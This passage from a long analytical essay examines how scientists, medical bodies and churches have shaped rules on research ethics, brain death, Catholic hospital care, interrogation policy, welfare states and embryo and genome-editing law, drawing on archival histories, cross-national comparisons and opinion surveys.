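One subject of discussion, mirror bacteria, resembled the problem of 1974 more closely than embryo editing does. Many of life's molecules come in only one of two mirror-image forms, and a mirror bacterium would have all of them reversed. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such an organism might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, which work by recognising molecules of the usual shape. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it either, so it might spread unchecked. The scientists recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence showed them to be safe, and that funders not pay for attempts to make them.

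Some of the authors had been working towards mirror cells. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota gave up that research, as Mertz had given up hers. The authors judged that a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so there is more time than Berg's committee had, and companies have little money at stake. Scientists disagree more about where to stop. Chemists already make small mirror-image molecules, which the body breaks down slowly and which may be useful as drugs, and the authors wanted that work to continue. A mirror ribosome, the machine that builds proteins, would help to make those drugs in quantity, but it would also be a large step towards a whole mirror cell.

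## Archives on medicine: research on people, the definition of death and Catholic hospitals

American officials were already enforcing rules through research grants before the gene-splicing guidelines of 1976. In 1966 the Public Health Service, the parent agency of NIH, told universities that it would pay for research on people only if a committee reviewed the plans. Written rules on consent had existed for decades by then, but many researchers ignored them.

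### Codes without enforcement

In 1931 Germany's interior ministry told doctors to get consent before they experimented on anyone. The instruction was still formally in force when doctors in Nazi concentration camps froze prisoners and infected them with typhus. After the war, American judges at Nuremberg tried 23 people, most of them doctors, for these and other crimes. Their judgment of August 1947 listed ten conditions for research on people, now known as the Nuremberg Code. The first is that the subject's voluntary consent is "absolutely essential". Others let the subject leave the experiment and require the researcher to stop if injury or death looks likely.

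The authorship of the Code is disputed. The physicians Andrew Ivy and Leo Alexander, who both testified for the prosecution, each claimed to have written it, according to Pediatrics Nationwide's *The True History of the Nuremberg Code* (2022), while the chief prosecutor credited one of the judges, Harold Sebring. The dates suggest that the doctors wrote most of it. *The Origins of Informed Consent*, a history of the pre-trial period, finds that Ivy had a code ready on 1 August 1946, four months before proceedings opened, and that Alexander developed Ivy's ideas. The American Medical Association adopted a short version of Ivy's rules that December, as the trial was starting. Ivy then cited them in court as the standard that American doctors accepted.

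The Nuremberg judges could punish only the defendants, but they meant the Nuremberg Code to cover all research on people, according to *The Nuremberg Code and the Nuremberg Trial*, a close reading of the judgment. American researchers mostly took the Code as a verdict on Nazis. The American College of Surgeons (2022) describes a widespread belief at the time that American investigators already behaved ethically and needed no oversight.

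In 1964 the World Medical Association, a federation of national medical associations, adopted the Declaration of Helsinki, whose rules suited working doctors better. A guardian could consent for someone who was unable to, and a doctor who combined research with treatment needed to ask for the patient's consent only where this was "consistent with patient psychology". In 1975 the association added review by an independent committee, and later revisions covered matters such as the registration of trials. The latest revision, in 2024, took 30 months (World Medical Association, *Revised Declaration of Helsinki adopted by the global medical community*, 2024). According to the association's background material, the drafting group had members from 19 countries, including one from the Vatican.

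The association cannot discipline researchers, so it relies on journals, funders and regulators to apply the declaration, and they can stop doing so. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted foreign drug trials that followed the declaration until 2008, when it switched to a different standard after years of argument over how far the declaration restricted the use of placebos.

### Beecher, Tuskegee and the review boards

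Henry Beecher, a Harvard anaesthetist, showed how little the codes had achieved. His article of June 1966 in the *New England Journal of Medicine* described 22 studies that had risked people's health or lives, mostly without proper consent. Harvard Magazine's *Brief life of Henry Knowles Beecher, anesthetist and late-blooming ethicist* (2017) gives some of his examples. Researchers had withheld treatment from people with typhoid and rheumatic fever, infected mentally disabled children with hepatitis, and injected live cancer cells into patients who did not know what the injections contained. Beecher had chosen his cases, so they could not show how common such work was. But he also reported that 12 of 100 consecutive human studies in one excellent journal seemed unethical.

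The chronology only partly supports the common view that Beecher brought about the review committees. The Public Health Service announced its policy in February 1966, four months before his article. He had raised the same cases at a conference in March 1965, where reporters picked up the story and colleagues rebuked him, so officials may well have heard of them. They also had other reasons to act. NIH had asked institutions to protect research subjects, but few had set up any system for doing so, according to the National Academies' *Preserving Public Trust* (2001). The 1963 cancer-cell injections at a Brooklyn hospital had already become a public scandal.

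Beecher also put more trust in a conscientious investigator than in committees, which he did not want to be the main safeguard. In the early 1960s he had helped Harvard resist the US Army's attempt to write principles based on the Nuremberg Code into its research contracts.

Under the 1966 policy, a researcher who avoided ethical review could cost the university its funding, whereas one who ignored Helsinki risked a colleague's disapproval. An institution that wanted a grant had to set up a committee to check the subjects' rights, the method of getting consent, and the balance of risks and benefits before the work began. In December the surgeon general confirmed that this applied to every study of people, including those in the behavioural and social sciences, as the National Academies report. Universities could hardly refuse, given how much money was involved. *How Talking Became Human Subjects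 Research*, a history of the boards, records that NIH had $8 million to spend in 1947 and over $1 billion a year by 1966.

The rule covered the agency's grantees but not the agency itself. Since 1932 the Public Health Service had been following about 400 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, to see how the disease progressed without treatment. Its doctors told the men they were receiving care for "bad blood", and withheld penicillin after it became the standard cure in the 1940s. They published their findings in medical journals for more than thirty years, so the profession had many chances to object. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the service tracing venereal disease, complained in 1966 and again in 1968. A panel made up almost entirely of doctors reviewed the study in 1969 and let it continue. It ended in 1972, after Buxtun went to the press.

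Congress held hearings and in 1974 passed the National Research Act, which wrote review boards into law and created a commission to work out the ethical principles behind them. The commission included lawyers, doctors, scientists and two ethicists trained in theology, Karen Lebacqz and the former Jesuit Albert Jonsen. Its Belmont Report, published in 1979, named three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. In practice these meant getting informed consent, weighing risks against benefits, and choosing subjects fairly. According to the University of Missouri–Kansas City's *History of Research Ethics*, the health department and the FDA issued rules based on Belmont in 1981, and in 1991 more than a dozen other departments and agencies adopted the core of the health department's rules, now called the Common Rule.

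Belmont therefore supplied a rationale for boards that already existed. The earlier codes influenced the content of the federal rules, which include consent and the right to withdraw much as Ivy and the judges had put them. American universities would probably have had some form of review without Nuremberg, because officials feared lawsuits and scandal, but reviewers might have considered the risks and paid less attention to consent.

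The boards have lasted 60 years, but they have two weaknesses. Most members work for the institution whose research they judge. The federal rules cover only federally funded work and studies that support an application to the FDA, unless an institution chooses to apply them more widely. In 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users, without asking them, to see whether this changed their moods. The Common Rule did not apply to the company.

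### Who decides when someone is dead

By the 1950s a ventilator could keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had stopped working. Bruno Haid, who ran the anaesthesia department of a surgical clinic in Innsbruck, asked Pope Pius XII whether doctors had to use the machine in hopeless cases, whether they could switch it off, and when such a patient was dead.

Pius XII (1957), in *Discurso del Santo Padre Pío XII sobre tres cuestiones de moral médica*, answered the first two questions with an old Catholic distinction. People must use ordinary means to preserve life, but they need not accept means that impose an extraordinary burden. A doctor could therefore remove the ventilator if the family reasonably asked for it, even though the heart would stop within minutes. On the third question, he said that doctors should define death and its moment. No religious or moral principle could determine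 whether a given patient had died, so the Church was not competent to decide it.

He also made two remarks that point the other way. He thought general considerations suggested that life continues as long as the vital functions do, even with artificial help, although he distinguished these functions from the mere life of organs. He also said that when doctors could not resolve a doubt, they should presume that the patient was alive.

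In 1968 Beecher chaired a Harvard committee on the definition of death. Its 13 members were mostly doctors, with a lawyer, a historian and an ethicist from the divinity school. Its report that year, *A Definition of Irreversible Coma*, proposed that patients were dead if they did not respond to anything, did not move or breathe unaided, and had no reflexes. A flat electrical recording of the brain could confirm this. Doctors first had to rule out extreme cold and sedative drugs as causes, and had to repeat the tests after 24 hours. The committee said a new criterion was needed because patients with no hope of recovery were a burden on families and hospitals, and because outdated criteria could cause disputes over organs for transplant.

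Critics have long suspected that transplants were the real purpose of redefining death, and the papers give them some support. A draft of June 1968 referred to a "great need" for the organs of the hopelessly comatose, and the dean of the medical school asked for different wording because readers would think the committee was redefining death to get organs. Two members were pioneers of kidney transplantation. However, one of them, Joseph Murray, had written to Beecher that deciding when a dying patient was dead was a separate problem, which doctors would face with or without transplants. Beecher's hospital was also short of beds, as the number of its hopelessly comatose patients had risen from 66 in 1954 to 398 in 1964. Transplantation was probably a secondary and embarrassing motive, which is why the drafters toned down the wording.

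The law followed the Harvard report within thirteen years. Kansas recognised brain death in 1970. In 1981 the presidential commission chaired by Morris Abram, which wrote *Splicing Life* the following year, joined the doctors' and lawyers' associations in backing a model statute, the Uniform Determination of Death Act. The act defines death as the irreversible end of either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain, which doctors determine by "accepted medical standards". All 50 states now treat brain death as legal death, and Harvard Gazette's *Death is universal, but sometimes murky* (2018) calls the Harvard report a foundation for that legislation. This is a clear case of rule drafting, although the committee wrote the medical criteria and lawyers wrote the statute.

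The Pope's influence is harder to measure. The Harvard committee cited only his address, using it to argue that the moment of death was a medical question, and left out his remark about vital functions. The citation shows that the drafters thought papal support useful, and it probably reassured Catholic doctors and hospitals, but it cannot show that anyone accepted brain death because of the Pope. The World Medical Association issued a similar statement in Sydney in the same month as the Harvard report, and doctors in countries with few Catholics accepted brain death too.

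Some religious thinkers still had doubts. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Death Committee Called Callous* reported attacks by philosophers and theologians a few years after the committee finished. New Jersey and New York later made allowances for families who object to brain death on religious grounds, largely in response to Orthodox Jews. At a Vatican conference in 2005, John Paul II repeated Pius XII's view that defining death was the doctor's job, but most of the speakers doubted the Harvard criteria, according to Catholic Culture. Three years later, the Vatican's newspaper ran a front-page article calling for the question to be reopened, as reported in BioEdge's *Vatican newspaper questions brain-death criteria*.

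The American bishops have also become more guarded about how doctors determine death. Their 2009 rules for hospitals, quoted in the National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Brain Death* (2019), told doctors to use "responsible and commonly accepted scientific criteria". The 2025 edition instead calls for "well-founded medical criteria" that establish death with moral certitude. The new wording would give a bishop who doubted the usual tests more room to say so.

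The address had a clearer effect on the withdrawal of treatment. De Georgia, in a history of brain death, presents the address as a response to growing concern about medical technology and futile care, and notes that the psychiatrist Frank Ayd published *The Hopeless Case* on the same problem in 1962. In 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court allowed the Catholic father of Karen Ann Quinlan, who was permanently unconscious but not brain-dead, to have her ventilator removed. The judges quoted Pius XII at length, but said they were using Catholic teaching to judge the father's sincerity, not as a precedent in civil law. Even so, it helped that the best-known family to ask for treatment to be withdrawn could show that their church allowed it.

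### Hospitals under the bishops' rules

The US Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB) can control what happens in a Catholic hospital without a change in the law or the agreement of the medical profession. Its *Ethical and Religious Directives for Catholic Health Care Services* (2025) require every Catholic hospital to adopt the directives as policy and to make compliance a condition of employment and of a doctor's right to practise there. The directives apply to staff and patients of any religion.

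The directives forbid abortion, sterilisation for contraception, in vitro fertilisation and assisted suicide. A hospital may not "promote or condone" contraception, in line with *Humanae Vitae*, the 1968 encyclical that many Catholic couples disregard. The seventh edition also bans hormones and surgery intended to change a patient's sex. Staff may not refer patients elsewhere for a forbidden treatment, but should help transfer them safely to a provider they have found independently.

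US bishops approved the new edition of the directives by 206 votes to 8, with seven abstentions (Zeale, *US bishops officially prohibit Catholic hospitals from providing sex change surgeries*, 2025). It becomes law in a diocese when the local bishop enacts it, as Minnesota's six bishops did on 11 February 2026 (Zeale, 2026). The local bishop also rules on mergers. Anything that comes under a Catholic hospital's control must follow the directives, so buying a secular hospital changes what its doctors may do.

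A bishop's final sanction is to declare that a hospital is no longer Catholic. In 2009 St Joseph's Hospital in Phoenix ended an 11-week pregnancy because its doctors believed the mother would otherwise die. Bishop Thomas Olmsted called this a direct abortion and in 2010 withdrew the hospital's Catholic status. The hospital stood by its decision and stayed open, though Mass could no longer be celebrated in its chapel. A hospital with its own income and a respected staff can evidently survive a break with its bishop, which makes it more striking that other Catholic hospitals generally obey theirs.

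Federal law protects the arrangement. In 1972 a judge ordered a Catholic hospital in Billings, Montana, to allow a sterilisation. Congress responded the next year with the Church Amendment, named after Senator Frank Church. Under it, hospitals that take federal money don't have to provide abortions or sterilisations against their religious beliefs. Without that law, the government could have used the hospitals' dependence on public money against the bishops, as it used research institutions' dependence to make review boards work.

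The United States has more than 600 Catholic hospitals, which treat more than one in seven patients on any given day, according to the Catholic Health Association's *Catholic Health Care in the United States* (2026). They make up about a tenth of the country's 6,100 hospitals, a total given in the American Hospital Association's *Fast Facts on U.S. Hospitals, 2026* (2026), and are larger than average. In 2020, the latest year with a figure for beds, they had at least one in six, according to *Catholic Hospital Mergers Pose Growing Threat to Abortion Access* (2025) from the Center for American Progress, a liberal research group. The center also reports that Catholic providers grew by 28.5 per cent between 2001 and 2020, while the number of other hospitals fell by nearly 14 per cent. KFF Health News calculates that Catholic-run hospitals handle 16 per cent of hospital births nationally and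 half of hospital births in Washington State.

For many patients the rules mean a second operation or a longer journey. It is usually easiest for a woman to have her tubes tied straight after giving birth, but a Catholic hospital will not do it then. The effect is greatest where there is no alternative. Community Catalyst (2020), a health advocacy group, found that more communities now have only a Catholic hospital.

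Miscarriage causes the most serious disputes. Under the directives, doctors may treat a pregnant woman's grave illness even if the fetus dies as a result, but they may not directly end the pregnancy before the fetus can survive outside the womb. ProPublica's *The Growth of Catholic Hospitals, by the Numbers* describes a Michigan woman who said that a Catholic hospital in Muskegon denied her proper care for a miscarriage because of the directives. The American Civil Liberties Union sued the bishops' conference on her behalf. Federal courts dismissed the case without a trial, so the bishops could write rules for hospitals without answering in court for the results.

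Defenders reply that nothing in the directives prevents good care in an obstetric emergency, and point to the hundreds of thousands of mothers and babies Catholic hospitals have cared for. The bishops appeal to the integrity of a Catholic hospital as a religious ministry with its own conscience, and say that patients who use one accept its public commitment to Church teaching. They add that a merger sometimes keeps the only hospital in an area open. The National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Celebrating the New Revision of the ERDs* welcomes the 2025 edition for similar reasons. The argument about patients' acceptance is fair when they had a choice of hospitals, but weak when they arrived by ambulance or their local hospital became Catholic in a merger.

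The bishops first issued national directives in 1971, so these rules easily meet the ten-year test. Most American hospitals provide sterilisation, so it is also reasonably clear that many Catholic hospitals would offer it under different owners.

### The psychologists and the Pentagon

A professional body can also use its authority to loosen a limit. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA and the US military used what the government called enhanced interrogation, which included sleep deprivation, painful positions and, at the CIA, waterboarding. Psychologists helped design and supervise some of the interrogations. In 2005 the American Psychological Association (APA) set up a task force to decide what its ethics allowed. The task force concluded that psychologists could take part in interrogations but not in torture or cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. Within a week, the APA's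 board made the task force's 12 guidelines official policy.

By 2014 critics and a book by the journalist James Risen had made the APA's denials of collusion hard to sustain, and its board hired a law firm to investigate. Hoffman, Carter and colleagues (2015), in *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture*, examined more than 50,000 documents and interviewed 148 people. They concluded that Stephen Behnke, the APA's ethics director, had worked secretly with Defense Department officials to write guidelines that would restrict the department no more than its own rules did. The drafters replaced a limit on causing psychological distress with wording handwritten by Morgan Banks, a senior army psychologist.

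The investigators identified several motives. The Defense Department employed many psychologists, gave them grants, and had run a trial that let them prescribe drugs. It was also deciding how large a role they would have in intelligence work. The APA also wanted good publicity and growth for the profession. Russ Newman, a powerful APA executive, took part in the process although his wife was a military psychologist who had supported interrogations at Guantánamo Bay. For three years afterwards, Behnke and military officials worked together to defeat attempts by the APA's own council to ban psychologists from such work.

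Some reports overstated these findings. PsychiatryOnline, for instance, wrote that the APA had colluded with both the CIA and the Defense Department. Hoffman and colleagues found that the APA had courted the CIA, but found no evidence that this shaped the 2005 guidelines. They also found no evidence that APA officials knew of the enhanced interrogation programme, only that they had strong reasons to suspect abuse and avoided finding out. They found that a 2002 change to the ethics code, which let psychologists obey orders that conflicted with the code, was not made to help interrogators.

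The APA accepted the main charge in a statement that refers to "individual collusion and organizational failures" (reprinted in Social Science Space, 2015). In August 2015 its council voted 157 to 1 to keep psychologists out of national security interrogations, and the military soon curbed their role at Guantánamo.

The accused rejected the findings. The Society for Military Psychology's *Hoffman Report* collects the objections of the APA's military division, which set up its own task force to respond. Military psychologists argued that the Defense Department had already tightened its rules against abuse by 2005, so the APA was not endorsing torture by agreeing with those rules. Behnke, Banks, Newman and others sued for defamation in 2017. The investigators had acknowledged that they could not compel witnesses, had no security clearance and had some gaps in the emails. Their account of private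 coordination is still convincing because it rests largely on messages the participants wrote at the time. The documents give much weaker support to the idea that the APA caused abuse, since the worst known cases came between 2002 and 2004, before the APA's ethics task force met.

Other professions set stricter rules. The American Medical Association already told doctors not to take part in executions. In 2006, according to Democracy Now!, it and the American Psychiatric Association both barred their members from military interrogations. The Pentagon responded by relying on psychologists instead. The psychiatrists' refusal could not stop the work while another profession with similar skills was willing to do it.

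## Comparisons between countries: where churches and scientists changed the law

Archives can show who drafted a rule, but rarely whether the country would have had the same rule without them. To investigate this, researchers compare countries. Some use every country with usable data to test whether the strength of its churches, or of a profession, predicts its laws after accounting for wealth, the parties in power and the constitution. Others take two or three countries that are alike in most ways but have different laws, and look for what else differs.

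Both designs have few countries to compare, because only about thirty rich or long-standing democracies have good data. A statistical model with six or seven explanatory variables can therefore give a different answer when a few countries are left out. Religious history is also hard to separate from other influences on the law. Catholic countries in Europe often border one another and copy one another's laws, and several had dictatorships in the twentieth century. Hardly any of them has changed its main religion in modern times, so researchers can rarely compare a country's laws before and after such a change.

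### Christian democracy and the welfare state

Huber, Ragin and Stephens (1993), in *Social Democracy, Christian Democracy, Constitutional Structure, and the Welfare State*, studied 17 rich democracies from the mid-1950s to the late 1980s. For each country, they separately added up the years since 1946 that Christian democratic and left-wing parties had governed, weighting years in coalition by the party's share of the coalition's seats. They tested whether these totals predicted three measures, each as a share of national income: cash payments such as pensions, a broader total of social security benefits that included medical care, and all government revenue. The model also allowed for income per head, unemployment, inflation, trade, the share of people over 65 and how easily a minority could block laws under the constitution.

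Each additional year of Christian democratic government was associated with an increase in social security benefits of about 0.17 percentage points of national income. Twenty years of governing alone would add about 3.4 points, the same as the increase estimated for a rise of four to six points in the share of people over 65. The estimate barely changed under different corrections for the similarity between observations from the same country or year, while the estimate for left-wing governments varied from 0.06 to 0.25.

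Seventeen countries over 31 years give more than 500 observations, but these contain less independent information than their number suggests because, as Huber and colleagues point out, a country's spending is nearly the same from one year to the next. They had to leave out union strength because the other variables already predicted 89 per cent of its variation. They also tried several groupings of centre, right and religious parties and reported the one with the strongest results, which probably makes the estimate slightly too large.

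Left-wing governments raised total revenue most, whereas Christian democratic ones mainly raised cash payments and had only a modest effect on the overall size of government. Christian democratic benefits followed earnings, so a well-paid clerk who fell ill stayed better off than a labourer who did. Huber and colleagues connect this to Catholic social teaching, including *Rerum Novarum*, and its principle of subsidiarity, which holds that the state should not do what a family or local community can do. They had comparable figures on income inequality for only ten of the countries, and among these they found no significant link between Christian democratic government and redistribution.

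The Dutch political scientist Kees van Kersbergen named this model in his doctoral thesis, *Social capitalism* (1991), which he published as a book in 1995. He argued that it was a distinct type of welfare state, neither liberal nor social democratic. His findings agree with those of Huber and colleagues, but the two aren't independent, because Stephens was one of his thesis examiners.

Germany and Italy show how the model survived. After the Second World War, left-wing parties in both countries wanted a single national insurance scheme. Christian democratic governments sided with the occupations that already had better schemes and kept those schemes separate. These arrangements lasted for decades, so they pass the ten-year test. But in Germany, separate treatment of occupations goes back to Bismarck, who spent the 1870s fighting the Catholic Church, and Christian democrats preserved much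 of it.

Manow (2009) instead explains the differences by electoral systems. He argues that countries with majority voting ended up with small welfare states, while under proportional representation the result depended on the social democrats' partners, which were farmers' parties in Scandinavia and Christian democrats on the continent. On this account, a religious party could matter only where the voting system gave it seats and a partner to bargain with. Huber and Stephens later restated the claim that the kind of welfare state a country got depended on which parties governed longest. With so few countries, it is difficult to tell which account is right, but in both, Christian democrats shaped the continental welfare states.

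Whether the churches did so is a separate question. Christian democratic parties drew on Catholic unions, farmers and professionals as well as the clergy, and their leaders wanted to be free to disagree with bishops. The welfare findings therefore support building organisations more than they support making pronouncements.

### Ireland and Italy

Grzymala-Busse's *Nations under God* (2015), the source of several earlier examples, compares churches' influence on laws about abortion, divorce, religious education, same-sex marriage and stem cell research. It pairs Ireland with Italy, Poland with Croatia, and the United States with Canada. She thinks quiet methods, which she calls institutional access, serve churches better than an alliance with a party. The term covers rule drafting, gatekeeping and private channels together, so her results can't show which of them gives churches their influence.

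For a church to gain a role in making law, the government has to be weak and the church has to have national standing, as in communist Poland. Croatia's church had that standing in the 1990s, but Franjo Tudjman's government could survive without its support and gave it no such role.

Ireland met both conditions at independence in 1922. Catholicism had become a mark of being Irish rather than British, and the new government believed it could not govern if the bishops opposed it. Politicians consulted them on legislation, and clergy chaired the Council of Education set up in 1950. Both main parties accepted the church's role, so it did not need to choose between them. Divorce remained illegal until 1995, and a 1983 referendum added a ban on abortion to the constitution.

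The Italian church had opposed Italian unification and could not claim to speak for the nation in the same way. After 1945 it backed the Christian Democrats, largely to keep the Communists out. The party won, paid for Catholic schools and hospitals, and then built its own support by handing out jobs and contracts, which made it less dependent on parish priests. Italians voted to keep legal divorce in 1974 and legal abortion in 1981. In 1984 a new agreement with the Vatican ended compulsory religious teaching in state schools. The church had its main later success after the Christian Democrats collapsed. In 2004 parliament restricted fertility treatment and embryo research, and the next year the church urged people to stay at home during a referendum on relaxing the law. Only 26 per cent voted, too few for the result to count.

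Grzymala-Busse gave each country up to two points in each area, one if politicians took up the church's language and one if the law followed its wishes. The scores are for 2014, apart from Ireland's referendum on same-sex marriage in May 2015.

| Area | Ireland | Italy |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 2 | 1 |
| Divorce | 2 | 0 |
| Religion in schools | 2 | 1 |
| Stem cell research | 2 | 1 |
| Same-sex marriage | 0 | 1 |
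| Total | 8 | 4 |

Some of these points are generous. Under her rule, a late defeat cancels earlier success, yet Ireland keeps full marks on divorce, which voters legalised against the church's advice. Italy gets a point for same-sex marriage because parliament had not legalised it, although the rule requires a change that legislators justified in Christian terms. Ireland would still be well ahead under strict scoring.

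She then compared 29 countries. Access was associated with about 2.2 more points of church influence out of ten in a model with 24 countries, and about 1.3 more in a model with 28 that left out public demand for church influence. Open alliances between a church and a party made no detectable difference in any version. She measured moral authority by the share of people who thought that belonging to the main religion was important to national identity. This also predicted influence, but only 28 per cent of the effect ran through access.

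Part of the correlation is built in, because state funding of church schools counts both as access for the church and as a policy success. The national-identity question hardly separates her main pair, with 58 per cent in Ireland and 52 per cent in Italy. The survey dates from 2003, after the abuse scandals had damaged the Irish church, so it may understate the earlier gap. Portugal reached 66 per cent and its church scored three. The history of Ireland and Italy supports her argument better than the regression does.

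Grzymala-Busse expected a church's political access to outlast its good name, and in Ireland it did for a time. Politicians avoided the issue of abortion for two decades after the scandals began. Then in 2018, after a citizens' assembly recommended change, 66 per cent of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. The church still runs close to nine in ten primary schools. In Poland the church grew close to the Law and Justice party, and in 2020 a constitutional court full of the party's appointees banned nearly all abortions. So an alliance with a party can get results, at least for a while. But huge protests followed the ruling, and the church's standing in polls fell, as Grzymala-Busse would have predicted.

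Recent American data also support her premise that people can respect a church and still not want it in politics. In Pew Research Center's *How Americans Feel About Religion's Influence in Government and Public Life* (2026), more than half of adults said religion played a positive role in society, and most wanted churches to stay out of day-to-day politics and not endorse candidates.

Comparing laws also leaves out how they work in practice. Pullan (2024) argues that European norms explain Italy's abortion policy better than Catholicism does, but that access to abortion can differ greatly between countries with similar laws. Italian law lets doctors refuse to perform abortions on grounds of conscience, and most gynaecologists do. A score based on legislation counts Italy as a defeat for the church and leaves out these refusals.

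### Embryo research

After biologists first isolated stem cells from human embryos in 1998, governments everywhere faced the question of how to regulate research on them. Economic incentives alone would have pushed them all towards permissive rules, but policies in western Europe ranged from a general ban to active support. The best predictor of a country's policy was its earlier decisions on assisted reproduction.

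Thomas Banchoff (2005), in *Path Dependence and Value-Driven Issues*, compares Britain and Germany, where people argued from much the same values of protecting human life and helping the sick. Britain had allowed licensed research on embryos up to 14 days old since 1990, and in 2001 Parliament added stem cell work to the list of permitted purposes. Germany had also legislated in 1990, but to ban research that destroys embryos. Its 2002 law kept the ban and let scientists import only stem cells made abroad before a fixed date. The Law Library of Congress's *Legal Treatment of Embryos Created Through IVF* shows that Germany still forbids research on embryos left over from fertility treatment, which Australia, France and Britain allow.

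Germany's strict embryo law seems to come from the memory of Nazi medicine and from arguments about the constitution's guarantee of human dignity. The usual explanations of policy, including religion, parties and economic interests, account fairly well for embryo laws across the rich democracies but not for Germany's. The Catholic bishops and the main Protestant body had published a joint declaration on protecting life in 1989, and much of the secular left and the Greens took their side, according to a 2011 comparison by AICGS, an American institute for German studies. The churches had not recruited these allies, and might have got a similar law by saying much less.

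American churches had fewer such allies. According to AICGS (2011), Catholic and most evangelical leaders opposed federal money for embryo research, while scientists, biotechnology companies and patients' groups campaigned for it. President Bush, a Republican, limited the money in 2001 to stem cells that already existed, but the limit depended on who was president, and President Obama, a Democrat, lifted it in 2009.

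### Heritable genome editing

In 2020, Françoise Baylis and colleagues published *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, the widest survey of laws on editing genes that children would inherit. They examined 106 countries and found relevant laws, guidelines or treaties in 96. Of these, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions, and none explicitly permitted it. Far fewer had decided about editing embryos in the laboratory, which 23 prohibited and 11 allowed.

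Religion explains little of this agreement. *International regulatory landscape and integration of corrective genome editing* reports an earlier survey of 14 countries that permitted research on embryonic stem cells, 13 of which banned changes to the germline. The 75 bans were also not all decided separately, because about thirty European countries have ratified the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997, which forbids heritable changes. Many of the bans are therefore older than the summits on genome editing, so the scientists who met there didn't bring them about.

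China jailed He Jiankui for practising medicine illegally because it had no criminal law against implanting edited embryos. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* describes six reforms that leading Chinese ethicists proposed in *Nature* in May 2019, including registration and monitoring of such research. China made implanting an edited embryo a crime in March 2021. The scandal is enough to explain the new crime, though the ethicists may have influenced the wider rules that followed. France loosened its rules for laboratory research in 2021 but kept its ban on heritable changes. In 2024 South Africa issued research guidelines that set conditions for heritable editing, which Baylis and other critics took as permission.

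International bodies have added few binding rules. The World Health Organization published a framework in 2021 and promised to review it within three years, but *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework* found no review by the end of 2025.

### Scientists in the comparisons

None of these cross-national studies includes a variable for scientific academies. Almost every rich democracy has an academy, so there is little variation to study, and nobody has data on trust in academies' advice comparable to church attendance figures. Finding no effect of academies would therefore not be evidence that they lack influence.

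The closest comparison comes from the American states. *The origins of human embryonic stem cell research policies* (2013) links state laws on stem cells to party politics, existing laws on moral questions, the policies of neighbouring states and the strength of the state's scientific community. That last measure can't separate the influence of respect for scientists' judgement from that of the jobs and investment they bring. In 2004 Californians approved $3 billion for stem cell research after a campaign that promised both cures and economic growth.

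Scientists' influence is easier to see in the text of a shared rule, such as the 14-day limit on embryo research. A British government committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed the limit in its 1984 report. One of its members, the biologist Anne McLaren, gave the committee a reason to choose 14 days, which is that at about that age a line of cells called the primitive streak appears and the embryo can no longer split into twins. The Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, notes that the limit entered British law in 1990 and then spread to legislation, guidelines and codes in many other countries. The limit has lasted more than thirty years, although the committee's authority came from ministers as well as from science.

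In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed its ban on growing embryos beyond 14 days, after researchers learned how to keep them alive for nearly that long. British law kept its 14-day limit, because only Parliament could change it.

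## Polls and survey experiments: do pronouncements change opinion?

Comparisons between countries show which laws passed, but bishops and popes usually write to ordinary believers, hoping that changes in opinion will later lead to changes in law. Survey researchers have tested whether opinion changed, mostly in the United States and mainly for two Catholic documents: *The Challenge of Peace*, the American bishops' 1983 letter on nuclear weapons, and *Laudato Si'*, Pope Francis's June 2015 encyclical on the environment.

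### What surveys can measure

A repeated poll asks the same question of a new random sample each time, so it shows only net change. If ten people in a hundred adopt a bishop's view and ten others turn against it, the total stays the same. The poll also cannot separate the influence of a bishop's letter from that of everything else that happened that year, so researchers usually compare Catholics, the letter's intended readers, with everyone else.

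In a panel survey, researchers interview the same people twice, which shows whose opinions changed and in which direction. But many people refuse the second interview, and those who accept may be the most interested in the subject. Being asked about the climate in March can also make someone pay more attention to the topic by October.

In a randomised survey experiment, researchers show a message to a randomly chosen group of respondents and not to the rest. The two groups are otherwise alike apart from small random differences, so a large enough gap between their answers must come from the message. This design gives the best evidence about cause. But respondents see the message because researchers show it to them, and they usually answer within minutes, so the experiment can't show how many people would otherwise have come across the message or how long they would have remembered it.

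### The bishops' letter of 1983

Before the bishops voted, an observer quoted in Time's *Bishops and the Bomb* predicted that the letter would have little long-term effect if it ended up in a filing cabinet. The bishops' conference did not set out to measure the letter's effect, and three years later one of its officials reported that nobody had surveyed it. Researchers had to rely on surveys designed for other purposes.

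The most useful survey was the General Social Survey, which the National Opinion Research Center in Chicago has run since 1972. It asks whether the country is spending too much, too little or about the right amount on a list of national problems, including "the military, armaments, and defense". Interviews are held mainly in the spring, so the 1983 round was nearly over when the bishops approved their letter on 3 May. Andrew Greeley, a priest and sociologist, compared the 1983 and 1984 rounds and concluded that opposition to arms spending among Catholics had risen by 20 per cent.

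Wald's *Religious Elites and Public Opinion* (1992) covered a longer run of years and found that Catholics turned sharply against military spending, but the shift soon faded. Catholics with strong ties to the church moved most, although most earlier studies had found devout Catholics more hawkish than lapsed ones. Catholics' answers on domestic spending stayed fairly steady, so they had not simply become more liberal about everything. By 1985, according to Gallup, Catholics were five points more likely than Protestants to think that the country spent too much on defence, about the same gap as before the letter.

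Other Americans were changing their minds too. *Trends in National Spending Priorities, 1973-1998* (Smith, 1999) reports that the share of all adults who thought military spending too high rose from 12 per cent in 1980 to 31.6 per cent in 1982, 34.3 per cent in 1983, 39.1 per cent in 1984 and 42 per cent in 1985. Most of that rise came before the letter, while the Reagan administration was expanding the defence budget.

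Greeley's claim is possible, but only if almost nobody except Catholics changed their views in 1984. Catholics were about a quarter of American adults, so a 20-point jump among them alone would have raised the national figure by about five points, and it rose by 4.8. In 1985 the national figure rose again while the gap between Catholics and Protestants shrank back to its usual size, so other Americans must have moved towards the Catholic position. The effect was therefore probably short-lived partly because everyone else caught up.

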